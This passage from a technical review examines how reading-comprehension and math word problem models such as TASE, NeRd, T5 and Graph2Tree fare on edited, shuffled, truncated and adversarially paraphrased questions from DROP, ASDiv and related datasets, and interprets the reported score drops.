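Geva and colleagues tested two reading-comprehension models. TASE marks the words that belong to the answer and has separate outputs for counts and signed numbers. UnifiedQA, a general language model already trained on several question-answering datasets, writes its answer as text. The team also trained both models on DROP with generated examples added. The "matched sample" in the table is a random selection with the same mix of edit types as the checked examples, but it keeps the invalid ones.

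| Test | TASE | TASE, with generated examples | UnifiedQA, no extra training | UnifiedQA, trained on DROP | UnifiedQA, DROP and generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP development set, F1 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 28.2 | 33.9 | 32.9 |
| All generated examples, F1 | 54.8 | 66.5 | 34.9 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Matched sample, F1 | 57.3 | 68.0 | 35.1 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| Valid examples, F1 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 37.9 |
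| Consistency, all generated examples | 35.7% | 48.9% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| Consistency, valid examples | 55.7% | 66.3% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 16.9% |

TASE scores 26.2 points lower on the matched sample than on DROP, but only 17.6 points lower on valid examples. Bad questions and wrong answer keys therefore account for roughly a third of the difference.

DROP has no yes/no questions, so TASE could not have learned to answer them. Geva and colleagues excluded the yes/no questions that their program had added from TASE's test, so those questions explain none of the difference in its scores.

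The tests of UnifiedQA did include yes/no questions. After training on DROP, the model scored only 8.1 on the full collection, but 26.9 on the matched sample, where a fifth of the questions are yes/no. These figures imply a score of roughly 6 on yes/no questions, where random guessing would give about 50. Training on DROP seems to have mostly stopped the model from answering yes or no. If it also scored about 6 on the valid yes/no questions, it must have scored about 35 on the other valid examples, slightly more than on DROP itself. UnifiedQA's fall to 8.1 is therefore poor evidence that it misreads edited questions.

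Another kind of unfamiliar question could still have affected TASE. Its largest drop, of almost 50 points, came on questions from which the program had removed a step. These make up 68% of the generated examples that TASE answered. They should be easier, since they ask only for an intermediate step of the original question. However, many simply ask for a fact in the passage, and the BiDAF filter had removed much of that kind of question from DROP. UnifiedQA, which had also trained on other datasets, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals. TASE's failure may thus partly reflect a lack of practice with simple questions. Geva and colleagues take it as a sign that TASE struggles with the intermediate steps of the original questions, which could also be true.

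The shortened questions do not account for all of TASE's losses. TASE also lost about 30 points when a sum was changed to a difference or the reverse, and at least 10 when a comparison was reversed. Those edits use only operations that are common in DROP.

*Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) reports results for six language models trained on DROP. The results use only the valid generated examples and leave out all yes/no questions. NT5, PReasM and POET had extra training in numerical reasoning beforehand. The table shows F1 scores.

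| Reader | DROP development set | Valid generated examples | DROP test set | Expert contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, large | 72.3 | 51.5 | 73.3 | 53.7 |
| T5, large | 76.1 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 53.4 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 82.0 | 63.6 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| NT5, small | 72.7 | 51.8 | 73.0 | 46.4 |
| PReasM, large | 80.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 | 57.3 |
| POET, large | 79.6 | 55.6 | 79.4 | 58.3 |

All six readers lost between 18 and 24 points on the generated examples and between 20 and 27 on the expert ones. Neither invalid items nor yes/no questions can explain the loss on the generated examples. Shortened questions may still contribute to it, but the expert edits often made questions longer and lowered scores about as much on average. The two collections have different weaknesses, so the similar losses on both are better evidence than either result alone that these readers often failed to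 respond correctly to a change in meaning.

### Training on edited questions

Adding generated examples to TASE's training raised its consistency on the full generated collection from 35.7% to 48.9% and left its score on DROP almost unchanged. But on the expert contrast set, its F1 score rose only from 60.4 to 61.1, and UnifiedQA's fell from 30.0 to 29.6. Geva and colleagues do not regard either change as significant. The models had improved on the kinds of edit the program makes, but not at following edits in general. It is similarly doubtful whether solvers trained on part of SVAMP get better at following edits in general.

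Training on a different kind of artificial data improved results on both collections. The 2022 paper with the six language models introduced 525,000 questions with invented passages. Each passage also supported a different answer to a slightly different question, so that skipping a step could lead to the wrong answer. For example, the passage for a question about Edward's touchdowns in the first quarter might also describe Tom's in the second.

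Training on these passages before DROP raised the six models' scores on the expert contrast set by 3.5 to 8.1 points. It also raised their scores on the ordinary test set by 2.3 to 7.4 points, so the gap between the two shrank by at most 4.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from better reading comprehension overall, and the models still scored much lower on the edited questions.

Language models can also write the edits. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write DROP-style questions and then add a reasoning step to each. They compared about 50 valid pairs with pairs from the expert contrast set. All five language models tested had higher consistency on the generated pairs (30% to 76%) than on the expert pairs (22% to 60%). The generated starting questions were also easier, so the edits alone do not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that a set of valid edits can be much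 easier than the set it is meant to replace, so checking validity is not enough.

### Words that cancel an event

Expert and generated edits can both produce questions unlike those in a reader's training data. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, designed a test that accounts for this. Their program wrote short reports of invented football (soccer) matches, each in three versions. In one, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, so Daniel scored the farthest goal. In the altered version, Daniel "almost" scores, so Collins scored the farthest goal. The control version omits the sentence about Daniel, so the answer is also Collins.

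They counted only reports for which a reader answered both the original and the control correctly. Such a reader can evidently handle the question and the style of the report, so a mistake on the altered version probably comes from the added words. A reader that got the original and control right for 1,000 reports, and the altered version right for 200 of those, would score 20%.

That was the average for twelve models trained on the DROP questions whose answer is a single span. The best model scored 40%, while people answered 87% of a sample of 100 altered reports correctly. Models with higher DROP scores did not always do better on the altered reports. One version of the language model ALBERT scored 81.8 F1 on these DROP questions and 40% on the altered reports, while a larger version scored 84.5 F1 and 23%.

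Across all the training datasets that Schlegel and colleagues tried, 82% of the readers' wrong answers to altered reports were the original answer. The readers had mostly ignored the change rather than been confused by it. Words like "almost" occur in their training passages but rarely affect the answer. In a sample of 647 questions from DROP and three other datasets, all with such a word near the answer, the word changed the answer only once.

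A BERT model trained on the invented reports, including altered ones, scored 98%. This suggests that such models can learn the distinction, and that the earlier ones failed because they lacked suitable training examples. But the reports' regular structure probably helped, since a version trained with the question's words masked still did better than random guessing.

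## DROP with scrambled questions and missing passages

Contrast sets and generated edits give a model a meaningful new question or passage and check whether its answer changes. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead scrambled DROP questions, cut them short or paired them with the wrong passage, and checked whether models still gave the old answer. A model that relies on both the question and the passage should then get most answers wrong, so any correct ones need an explanation.

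They tested six published models on 6,848 questions from DROP's development set. Of these, 5,850 have numerical answers. The other 998 are comparison questions, such as whether a place has more households or people, which they found by searching for comparative words like "larger".

### Shuffled words

The shuffling method comes from *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020). A program cuts a question into pieces of one, two or three words and puts them in random order. One DROP question asks how many years it took a population to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. It ends "to decrease to How many years for the population?" when shuffled in pieces of three words, and begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population about 1100" when shuffled word by word. The table shows F1 scores.

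| Model | Original questions | Pieces of three words | Pieces of two words | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 45.7 | 41.9 | 39.1 | 37.2 |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 50.0 |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| TASE | 79.2 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 34.4 |
| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 45.6 |

Random guessing can't explain these scores. Subtracting one random number in the passage from another answers 1.8% of the questions correctly, and drawing a random answer from the training data answers 2.5% correctly. In that respect, the result is more striking than the one by Pham and colleagues that inspired it. They tested models on six tasks with only two possible labels, where random guessing would preserve half of the correct answers. On five of the tasks, the models kept between 75% and 90% of their correct answers when individual words were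 shuffled. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about chance, as it should.

NeRd and TASE score almost equally well on the original questions, but when single words are shuffled, NeRd keeps 77% of its score and TASE only 43%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues note that models built on BERT, such as NeRd, generally held up better than those built on RoBERTa, such as TASE. This doesn't show that NeRd understands the questions better, because a model that uses word order should score lower when that order is lost. TASE may have relied more on word order, or it may just be bad at handling garbled text.

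### Restoring the order

The shuffled questions still contain a lot of information. A person could probably work out what the scrambled population question asks from the words "many", "years", "population" and "decrease", and a population that decreased must have started at the larger number. If a model reasons in a similar way, a correct answer doesn't show that it used a shortcut.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, measured how much can be recovered by reordering shuffled words. Their program rearranges the words step by step, searching for the order to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. They then tested BERT on a task from Pham and colleagues' set, judging whether two Quora questions mean the same. BERT's accuracy was 87.3% on the original questions, 72.3% on shuffled ones, and 84.4% after the program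 had reordered the shuffled words. Three people also compared reordered Wikipedia sentences with the originals, and judged that more than half of those with fewer than 20 words had kept the same or a similar meaning. The DROP questions in the shuffling test average 12 words.

Some shuffled sentences can't be restored with confidence. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put shuffled words back in order. It succeeded on 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only Sam can do the throwing, but on only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about the same as guessing who beat whom.

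DROP can contain questions of both kinds. If the two players in "How many field goals did Kasay kick before Prater's first?" changed places, the words would be the same but the answer would be different. Scores on such questions alone would be more informative, because even a model that was perfect at unscrambling would often have to guess the original order. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report only overall scores and scores grouped by how many numbers the passage contains.

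They also did not test people on the shuffled questions, and people may be worse at this than the population example suggests. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, gave two experts 200 scrambled pairs of sentences from MultiNLI. One expert labelled 58% of the pairs correctly and the other 38%, where guessing would give about 33%. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs it got right. The experts' task was also harder than the DROP test, because both sentences were scrambled, while in DROP the passage is intact and can help a person or a model guess the original question.

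Shuffling results are still hard to interpret for large language models. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) found that shuffling the words in supporting facts barely affected the models' performance, and raises the possibility that the models restore the order internally. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract an answer from damaged reasoning text, using problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but at most 2.7% when they were replaced with random words. The words themselves therefore carried most of the usable information, but the results don't show whether a model reconstructs their order or manages without it.

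### The first few words

In a second test, the models received only the beginning of each question, so they couldn't recover the full question by rearranging the words. The question about the population became "How many", "How many years" or "How many years did it".

Given only five words of each question, the six models scored between 19.2 and 25.7 F1. They scored between 11.4 and 15.4 with three words, and between 3.8 and 8.7 with two. Al-Negheimish and colleagues take this as a sign that models can answer by recognizing the type of question from a few words. But even with five words, every model except NAQANet lost between two thirds and three quarters of its original score, so most of those models' correct answers depended on the rest of the question.

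Guessing explains part of the remaining score. If a passage mentions only two years, "How many years did it" leaves one obvious subtraction, and a person would make the same guess. Scores did fall as passages contained more numbers. Given only five words of each question, MTMSN scored 30.3 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 16.7 on those with more than 23. Scores on shuffled questions showed no clear pattern of this kind.

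DROP's answers are also unevenly distributed. The five most common ones cover almost 20% of the data and are the same in the training and development sets. Always giving the most common answer should be right about 4% of the time or more, so the scores with two words are not much better than a fixed guess. Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated the questions with the ten most common answers from the rest to check how much NeRd benefited from this uneven distribution.

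| Words given to NeRd | Exact match, ten most common answers | Exact match, other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Three | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Five | 30.8% | 22.2% |

With two words, NeRd was about four times as accurate on the common answers. With five, the relative gap was much smaller, so answer frequency alone does not explain the higher scores.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also suspect the repetitive format of the passages, which mostly describe a football game, a place's census or a historical event. For example, a model trained on thousands of questions about football reports could learn that "How many yards was the" often continues with "longest field goal" or "longest touchdown pass". It could then look for a suitable number without using the rest of the question. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the format.

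Researchers now also use truncated questions to detect whether a language model has memorized a test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives models part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and treats a high rate of correct answers as a possible sign that the problem was in the training data. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) studies how often such tests raise false alarms or miss real memorization. The DROP results show how a false alarm can arise. The six models had not trained on the development questions, but they correctly answered up to a quarter of them from five words because the questions and answers were predictable.

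### The wrong passage

Correct answers are harder to justify when an unrelated text replaces the passage than when the question's words are shuffled, because a model may be able to reconstruct the question from those words but has no information from which to reconstruct the passage.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues replaced each question's passage in three ways: with a random passage from the same set, with the text "This is a sentence.", and with one fixed passage from the hidden test set. Overall, the models scored between 7.8 and 16.9 F1. Most of the correct answers were to comparison questions. The table shows how many comparison questions each model answered correctly with the right passage, and what share of those answers stayed correct without it.

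| Model | Correct with the right passage, out of 998 | Still correct, random passage | Still correct, "This is a sentence." | Still correct, fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 57% | 25% | 37% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56% | Failed to run | 58% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| TASE | 829 | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22% | 16% | 28% |

A typical comparison question names both possible answers, as in "households or people?", so a model can copy one of them without a passage. Picking at random would preserve about 50% of its correct answers. MTMSN and TASE kept only a little more than that, so guessing could explain most of their results.

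NAQANet's results are much harder to explain by guessing. With a random passage, it answered at least 621 of the 998 comparison questions correctly, while guessing between two options would give about 499, so the questions must contain some cue to their answers. On the questions it got right, NAQANet also almost always gave the same answer whatever the passage was. This alone wouldn't prove that there is a cue, because a model that always named the first option would keep 100% of its correct answers even if it was right only half the time.

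One likely cue is the order of the options, since Ran and colleagues had found that the correct one often comes first. Another is the general knowledge that a place can't have more households than people if every household has at least one member. A person could also answer that question without the passage, which makes it a poor test of reading, but "people" is still the correct answer.

NumNet+ kept far fewer of its answers than it would have by guessing between the two options, so it must often have answered with something else, such as a number or words from the wrong passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the model's graph of the passage's numbers influences its decision. The low figures are evidence that the passage affects NumNet+'s answers, but they don't measure how sensibly it responds to a wrong passage, since naming an irrelevant number is no better than naming one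 of the two options.

The numerical questions look much less vulnerable. With a random passage, TASE gave exactly the right answer to 15.2% of all questions, or about 1,043. At least 523 of these were comparison questions, which leaves at most 520 of the 5,850 numerical ones, or 9%. The same calculation gives upper limits between 4% and 8% for the other models. Because a few common answers cover so much of the data, these results are little evidence that the models can answer numerical questions without reading the passage.

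A model trained only on questions might do better, because it would have to learn whatever cues they contain. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tried question-only and passage-only models on five earlier reading tests. The passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 simple tasks in bAbI. Dua and colleagues tried a question-only model on DROP, but it could only copy words, so its result doesn't show how well a question-only model could do.

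The wrong-passage test is also weak because DROP gives models no way to mark a question as unanswerable. The reading datasets that Elazar and colleagues used for a similar test include unanswerable questions, so a model can learn to reject a mismatched passage. Training on mismatched texts can also help. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs from MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, to the training data of the model T5-large, it changed its verdict on 99.7% of new mismatches, up from 71.5%. Its ordinary accuracy remained 89.3%. Models may therefore fail to notice a wrong text partly because they never saw one in training.

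### What partial inputs can reveal

As Srikanth and Rudinger showed for language inference, a model may use the whole input even when part of it is enough to guess the answer. TASE may do this, since it answered many more comparison questions correctly with the right passage than it is known to have answered without it. The argument is weaker for NAQANet, because the right passage made almost no difference to its results on comparison questions.

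Answering correctly from part of the input can also take skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) studied language models that received the options of a multiple-choice question but not the question. Some of their correct answers came from shallow cues, but for others the models inferred the missing question and then solved it. A high score on partial input therefore doesn't by itself show that the model or the test is flawed.

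A low score on partial inputs doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this with an SNLI classifier that was right 70.1% of the time when given only the hypothesis, and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" led the classifier to correctly choose contradiction, apparently because children in similar training examples smile at cameras. A person could infer almost nothing from "camera" about whether the boy is crying, and the classifier could use the noun only in combination with the hypothesis.

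The DROP shortcut of naming whichever event the passage mentions first also depends on both parts of the input. The question identifies the events, and the passage determines which one is mentioned first. A model using this shortcut would lose much of its accuracy with the wrong passage, even though it never compares dates. NumNet+ could therefore be using the shortcut despite its low scores in the wrong-passage test. The examples with reordered events in the expert contrast set are a better test of whether it does.

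## Automatic attacks on wording and numbers in ASDiv and DROP

Scrambling a question removes part of its meaning, so a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Other experimenters wrote programs that change an item's wording or numbers but keep it solvable. The correct answer should stay the same or change to one the experimenters can work out.

### Reordered questions and paraphrases

Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, attacked Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree on MAWPS and ASDiv-A with two kinds of changes that keep the answer the same. One moves the question to the front. In one example, Tim has 5 books, Mike has 7, and the solver must find the total. The altered version starts with the question and continues "given that Tim has 5 books and Mike has 7 books". The solver's equation changed from 5 + 7 to 5 × 7.

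The other change is a search for a paraphrase that the solver gets wrong:

1. A language model writes seven paraphrases of each sentence.
2. The program discards a paraphrase if a number no longer belongs to the same person and object.
3. It combines the remaining paraphrases and the original sentences in every possible way.
4. It gives these combinations to the solver until one of them changes the solver's equation.

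The table shows the accuracy of solvers trained without a pretrained language model.

| Solver | MAWPS, original | Question first | Paraphrase search | ASDiv-A, original | Question first | Paraphrase search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 53.0% | 18.2% | 10.5% | 54.5% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| GTS | 82.6% | 32.3% | 22.7% | 71.4% | 30.5% | 21.2% |
| Graph2Tree | 83.7% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 77.4% | 33.5% | 23.8% |

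On ASDiv-A, Graph2Tree lost 44 points when the question came first and 54 under the paraphrase search. Seq2Seq lost fewer points but a larger share of its correct answers. Seq2Seq's starting score on MAWPS is oddly low, since Patel and colleagues got 79.7% with the same design.

Moving a question that contains a number to the start of the problem also renumbers the placeholders, as reordering the objects did in SVAMP. In one problem, Oliver earns 10 dollars, spends 4 on mower blades, and wants to know how many 3-dollar games he can buy with the rest. The correct template is (n1 − n2) ÷ n3. With the question first, the 3 becomes n1 and the template becomes (n2 − n3) ÷ n1. For this reason, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) updated the equation for each reordered problem they used for training in *Textual Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Solving Math Word Problems*. But the order of the numbers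 can't explain every failure, because it stays the same in the problem about Tim's and Mike's books.

Three people checked each altered problem. They judged that about 86% still led to the original equation, and rated the grammar about 4.6 out of 5 on average. Kumar and colleagues then removed the invalid problems by hand. In one, "5 carnations and 5 roses" had become "5 and 5 roses".

The solver clearly fails on some of the problems they list as valid. In one, Dennis has 12 pencils in 3 boxes, and the solver correctly computed 12 ÷ 3 when asked how many must go in each box. When the question was reworded as "Find the number of pencils in each box", it computed 12 − 3.

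Another listed problem suggests that the check was lenient. A teacher has 7 worksheets to grade, grades 3, and receives 4 more. The paraphrase reads "3 would be graded if she graded it", which barely makes sense. The solver wrote the same wrong equation for both versions, 7 + 3 − 4 instead of 7 − 3 + 4, so the attack had no effect.

### Worst cases and averages

The paraphrase search counts a problem as failed if the solver gets even one version wrong. A problem with three sentences can have up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 versions, because each sentence has seven paraphrases and the original. Suppose a solver fails on one version in a thousand, at random. The chance that at least one of the 512 fails is

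1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 40%

The solver would then score about 60% under the search, although it would answer 99.9% of randomly chosen paraphrases correctly. A real solver that fails on one wording will often fail on similar ones, so its failures are not independent and the effect is usually smaller. The scores under the search are still worst cases. They matter if someone is deliberately choosing words to mislead the solver, but they don't measure how often ordinary rewording would mislead it.

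A search also tends to select bad paraphrases, because a model is especially likely to produce a wrong equation when the text has lost a necessary detail. If the scores include the roughly 14% of altered problems that failed the human check, those problems could account for about 7 of the 54 points that Graph2Tree lost.

Moving the question to the front gives each problem only one altered version and involves no search, so the loss of 44 points is an average for that change. The loss is still very large, but much of it seems to come from how little English the solvers had learned from one or two thousand problems. With word representations from BERT, Graph2Tree scored 62.7% on the reordered ASDiv-A problems instead of 33.5%, while its accuracy on the original problems rose by only about 5 points.

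A later experiment by the same team gives a similar average. In *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect*, Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2022) randomly shuffled the sentences of each problem, and the accuracy of Graph2Tree with BERT on ASDiv-A fell from 82.7% to 60.7%. The same kind of solver had fallen to 42.6% under the paraphrase search.

Shen and colleagues reused 239 of the ASDiv paraphrase attacks as a fixed test for a new solver. The search chose these versions because earlier solvers failed on them, and a new solver may have quite different weaknesses. Its score on this set therefore measures neither its worst-case nor its average performance.

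### Eight perturbations

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering*, made one altered version of each item and did not search for failures. They used eight perturbations, each meant to test a particular skill, such as recognizing a number or choosing which numbers to use. The table shortens their examples and includes the equations written by the language model T5, which had solved all eight original problems correctly.

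| Perturbation | Altered problem | Correct equation | T5's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in words | A mailman has one hundred and ninety-two pieces of junk mail for four blocks. How many does each block get? | 192 ÷ 4 | 92 ÷ 4 |
| ".0" added | There were 105.0 parents and 698.0 pupils. How many people were there? | 105 + 698 | 105 + 688 |
| Decimals | Tony had $20.2 and spent $8.5 and $3.5. How much is left? | 20.2 − 8.5 − 3.5 | 208.52 − 3.5 |
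| Larger values | Frank had $1281, bought toys, and has $478 left. How much did the toys cost? (originally $16 and $8) | 1281 − 478 | 1215 − 878 |
| "Not" aside | A ride costs 6 (not 30) tickets. How many tickets do 8 (not 119) friends need? | 6 × 8 | 8 × 119 |
| Unrelated sentence | John has twelve shirts and buys four more. Frank had $16. How many shirts does John have? | 12 + 4 | 16 + 12 |
| Changed operation | Jack got 8 emails in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. How many more did he get in the morning? (originally: how many that day?) | 8 − 2 | 8 + 2 |
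| Changed order | There are 81 DVDs in a book that holds 126. How many more fit? (originally the 126 came first) | 126 − 81 | 81 − 126 |

The edits that introduce decimals, use larger values or change the operation also change the answer, while the other five preserve it. For ASDiv-A, people changed the operation and order by hand, and a program made the other edits.

Xu and colleagues could apply only four of the eight attacks to DROP. A program that changes the values in a passage, by adding decimals or making them larger, has to calculate a new answer, but DROP doesn't record which numbers produced the old one. Changing the operation would also require knowing the original calculation. Changing the order of sentences would confuse people as well as models, because DROP's passages describe events in sequence. The experts who made the DROP contrast set avoided these problems by editing each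 item individually.

Xu and colleagues trained four solvers to write equations for ASDiv-A. The language models T5, BART and GPT-2 receive the digits, while Graph2Tree receives placeholders instead. On DROP's numerical questions, T5 and BART wrote the answer directly. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | T5, ASDiv-A | BART, ASDiv-A | GPT-2, ASDiv-A | Graph2Tree, ASDiv-A | T5, DROP | BART, DROP |
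|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before changes | 73.0% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 68.6% | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Numbers in words | −18.9 | −27.1 | −12.3 | −7.4 | −10.6 | −14.7 |
| ".0" added | −11.5 | −15.6 | −10.7 | +1.1 | −7.7 | −11.1 |
| Decimals | −36.9 | −21.3 | −9.0 | +0.6 | | |
| Larger values | −14.8 | −18.0 | −13.1 | −6.6 | | |
| "Not" aside | −44.3 | −29.5 | −11.5 | −33.9 | −9.6 | −13.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | −27.9 | −45.9 | −28.7 | −54.6 | −11.8 | −11.7 |
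| Changed operation | −27.9 | −35.3 | −23.8 | −21.9 | | |
| Changed order | −5.7 | −4.1 | −7.4 | −7.1 | | |

Adding an unrelated sentence to the problem caused the largest drop on ASDiv-A. Graph2Tree then answered 13.9% of problems correctly, and its equation accuracy, the measure Xu and colleagues cite in their abstract, fell by 53.8 points. For BART on DROP, writing the numbers in words caused the largest drop, which is 13.8 points in the abstract but 14.7 in the results table.

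The ASDiv-A figures are rough because the test set contained only 122 problems. Each problem is worth 0.8 points, and an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Results also vary with the training settings. With an unrelated sentence added to the problems, T5's loss in equation accuracy ranged from 21 to 40 points across three settings. Differences of a few points between solvers are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but a loss of 50 points is far too large to be chance. The DROP test had 5,283 questions, so its margin of error is just over one point.

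### Changed values and extra numbers

T5's errors with changed numbers are mostly errors in copying the numbers into the equation, since on ASDiv-A a program does the calculation. In the examples, T5 turned 698 into 688 and 1281 into 1215. This may be partly because language models split numbers into pieces. T5, for example, receives 768 as 7 and 68. The models did even worse when they had to produce the result as well as the equation, with T5 getting 2.5% of the problems right and BART 9.0%.

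Graph2Tree replaces numbers with placeholders, which prevents copying errors. It receives the same input for 105 and 105.0, so adding ".0" could not affect it. Decimals hardly affected it either, but larger values lowered its score by 6.6 points, probably because it also records how the numbers rank by size. Xu and colleagues' program added a separate random amount, averaging about 1,000, to each number. Frank's $16 and $8 could therefore become $916 and $1,108, which would leave him with more money after buying toys than before. The listed conditions for selecting problems do not rule this out.

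Comparing two versions of GPT-2 isolates the effect of placeholders. One version received the digits, and the other received only placeholders, with no information about which numbers were larger. The table shows the share of correct answers on ASDiv-A.

| Perturbation | GPT-2 with digits | GPT-2 with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 57.4% |
| ".0" added | 34.4% | 57.4% |
| Decimals | 36.1% | 57.4% |
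| Larger values | 32.0% | 57.4% |
| Numbers in words | 32.8% | 47.5% |
| "Not" aside | 33.6% | 22.1% |
| Unrelated sentence | 16.4% | 11.5% |
| Changed operation | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| Changed order | 37.7% | 36.1% |

When placeholders replaced the numbers, changing the values had no effect. Writing numbers in words still did some harm, because the program that inserts the placeholders must first recognize each number, and its rules miss some forms.

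Extra numbers did more harm with placeholders than with digits. In the problem about the ride, 6 and 8 were originally n1 and n2, and the answer was n1 × n2. With the asides added, the text contains n1, n2, n3 and n4, and the answer is n1 × n3. Placeholders hide the values but still show how many numbers there are, and they label each number by its position. Using every number in the text usually works on ASDiv-A, and this shortcut probably also misled Graph2Tree on SVAMP's problems with irrelevant information.

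On DROP, the unrelated sentence lowered the scores of T5 and BART by only about 12 points each. These models had to learn to ignore most of the numbers in a passage, so one more makes less difference. Part of this loss may come from a flaw in the test, because the program took the added sentence at random from the dataset, where many passages are football reports. A sentence about another field goal would be irrelevant to most questions, but it could change the correct answer to a question about the longest field goal.

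### Right answers from unexpected equations

Reordering the sentences lowered T5's equation accuracy on ASDiv-A by 34.4 points but its answer accuracy by only 5.7. For BART, the losses were 33.6 and 4.1 points.

The difference arises because two equations can give the same result without matching. Suppose a story mentions 5 books and then 7, and the answer key has 5 + 7. If the sentences change places, a solver may well write 7 + 5, which gives the right answer but fails a strict comparison of equations. The same happens with multiplication. With subtraction and division, the order affects the result, as in the DVD problem, where 81 − 126 gives −45 instead of 45.

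T5 answered 67.2% of the reordered problems correctly, but its equation matched the key for only 33.6%, so half of its correct answers came from equations that did not match. Adding ".0" to numbers similarly lowered T5's equation accuracy by 37.7 points but its answer accuracy by only 11.5. Answer accuracy is the better measure in both cases, and by that measure reordering was one of the least harmful perturbations.

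### Training on perturbed problems

One remedy is to add altered problems to the training data. When Kumar and colleagues did this in 2021, Graph2Tree's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 54.8% on reordered ASDiv-A problems, but only from 23.8% to 33.0% under the paraphrase search. Reordering follows one pattern, which a solver can learn. The paraphrase search started again against each retrained solver, so it could look for paraphrases that still caused errors.

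In 2022, the team made training sets several times larger. A program paraphrased the question, then altered the rest of the problem by replacing names or words, translating it into other languages and back, or moving the question. It gave priority to versions that were close to the original in meaning but hard for an existing solver. People judged that about 90% to 94% of these problems kept the original equation, so some of the new training examples were wrong.

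Graph2Tree's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.5% on MAWPS and from 82.7% to 86.3% on ASDiv-A. On SVAMP, it rose only from 41.2% to 43.8%. Kumar and colleagues point out that the larger training set still had few equation templates. Their method also kept the equation the same in every altered problem. This could teach a solver to ignore irrelevant changes in wording, but many SVAMP problems require a different equation after a small change.

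Xu and colleagues trained solvers on each of their perturbations separately and tested them on new items with the same perturbation. The table shows the resulting difference from the original accuracy, in percentage points. It leaves out the perturbation that changes the operation because ASDiv-A had to be edited by hand for it.

| Perturbation | T5, ASDiv-A | BART, ASDiv-A | GPT-2, ASDiv-A | Graph2Tree, ASDiv-A | T5, DROP | BART, DROP |
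|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in words | −13.9 | −24.6 | +2.5 | −7.4 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| ".0" added | −12.3 | −6.6 | +4.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Decimals | −14.8 | −4.9 | +4.1 | +0.3 | | |
| Larger values | −20.5 | −9.8 | −9.0 | −6.0 | | |
| "Not" aside | −16.4 | −7.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −5.1 | −1.8 |
| Unrelated sentence | +1.6 | −4.1 | −18.0 | −17.8 | −11.3 | −10.4 |
| Changed order | −4.1 | −7.4 | +23.8 | −7.9 | | |

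GPT-2's gain of 23.8 points from a changed order may be the result of a copying error, because its equation and answer accuracy in this test, 42.6% and 68.9%, are identical to T5's.

Only 10 of the 36 scores in the table are more than 10 points below the original, and half of those are T5's on ASDiv-A. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that most scores stayed more than 10% below the original level is therefore too pessimistic for answers on these two datasets. On DROP, training removed nearly all of the loss from writing numbers as words and from adding ".0".

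But the solvers may have recovered without getting any better at judging relevance. The aside always has the form "(not 30)", so they could simply learn to skip a number in brackets after "not". Unrelated sentences have no such marker, but T5 and BART still learned to disregard them on ASDiv-A, perhaps because their earlier training on large amounts of text helped them detect that Frank's money has nothing to do with John's shirts. Graph2Tree recovered only about two thirds of its loss. On DROP, training hardly helped with unrelated sentences, which would make sense if some of them had changed the answer.

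### Numbers outside the training range

Multiplying every distance in a football report by 30 does not change which field goal is the longest. A model that can compare numbers should still identify that field goal, even if its training data contained no numbers that large.

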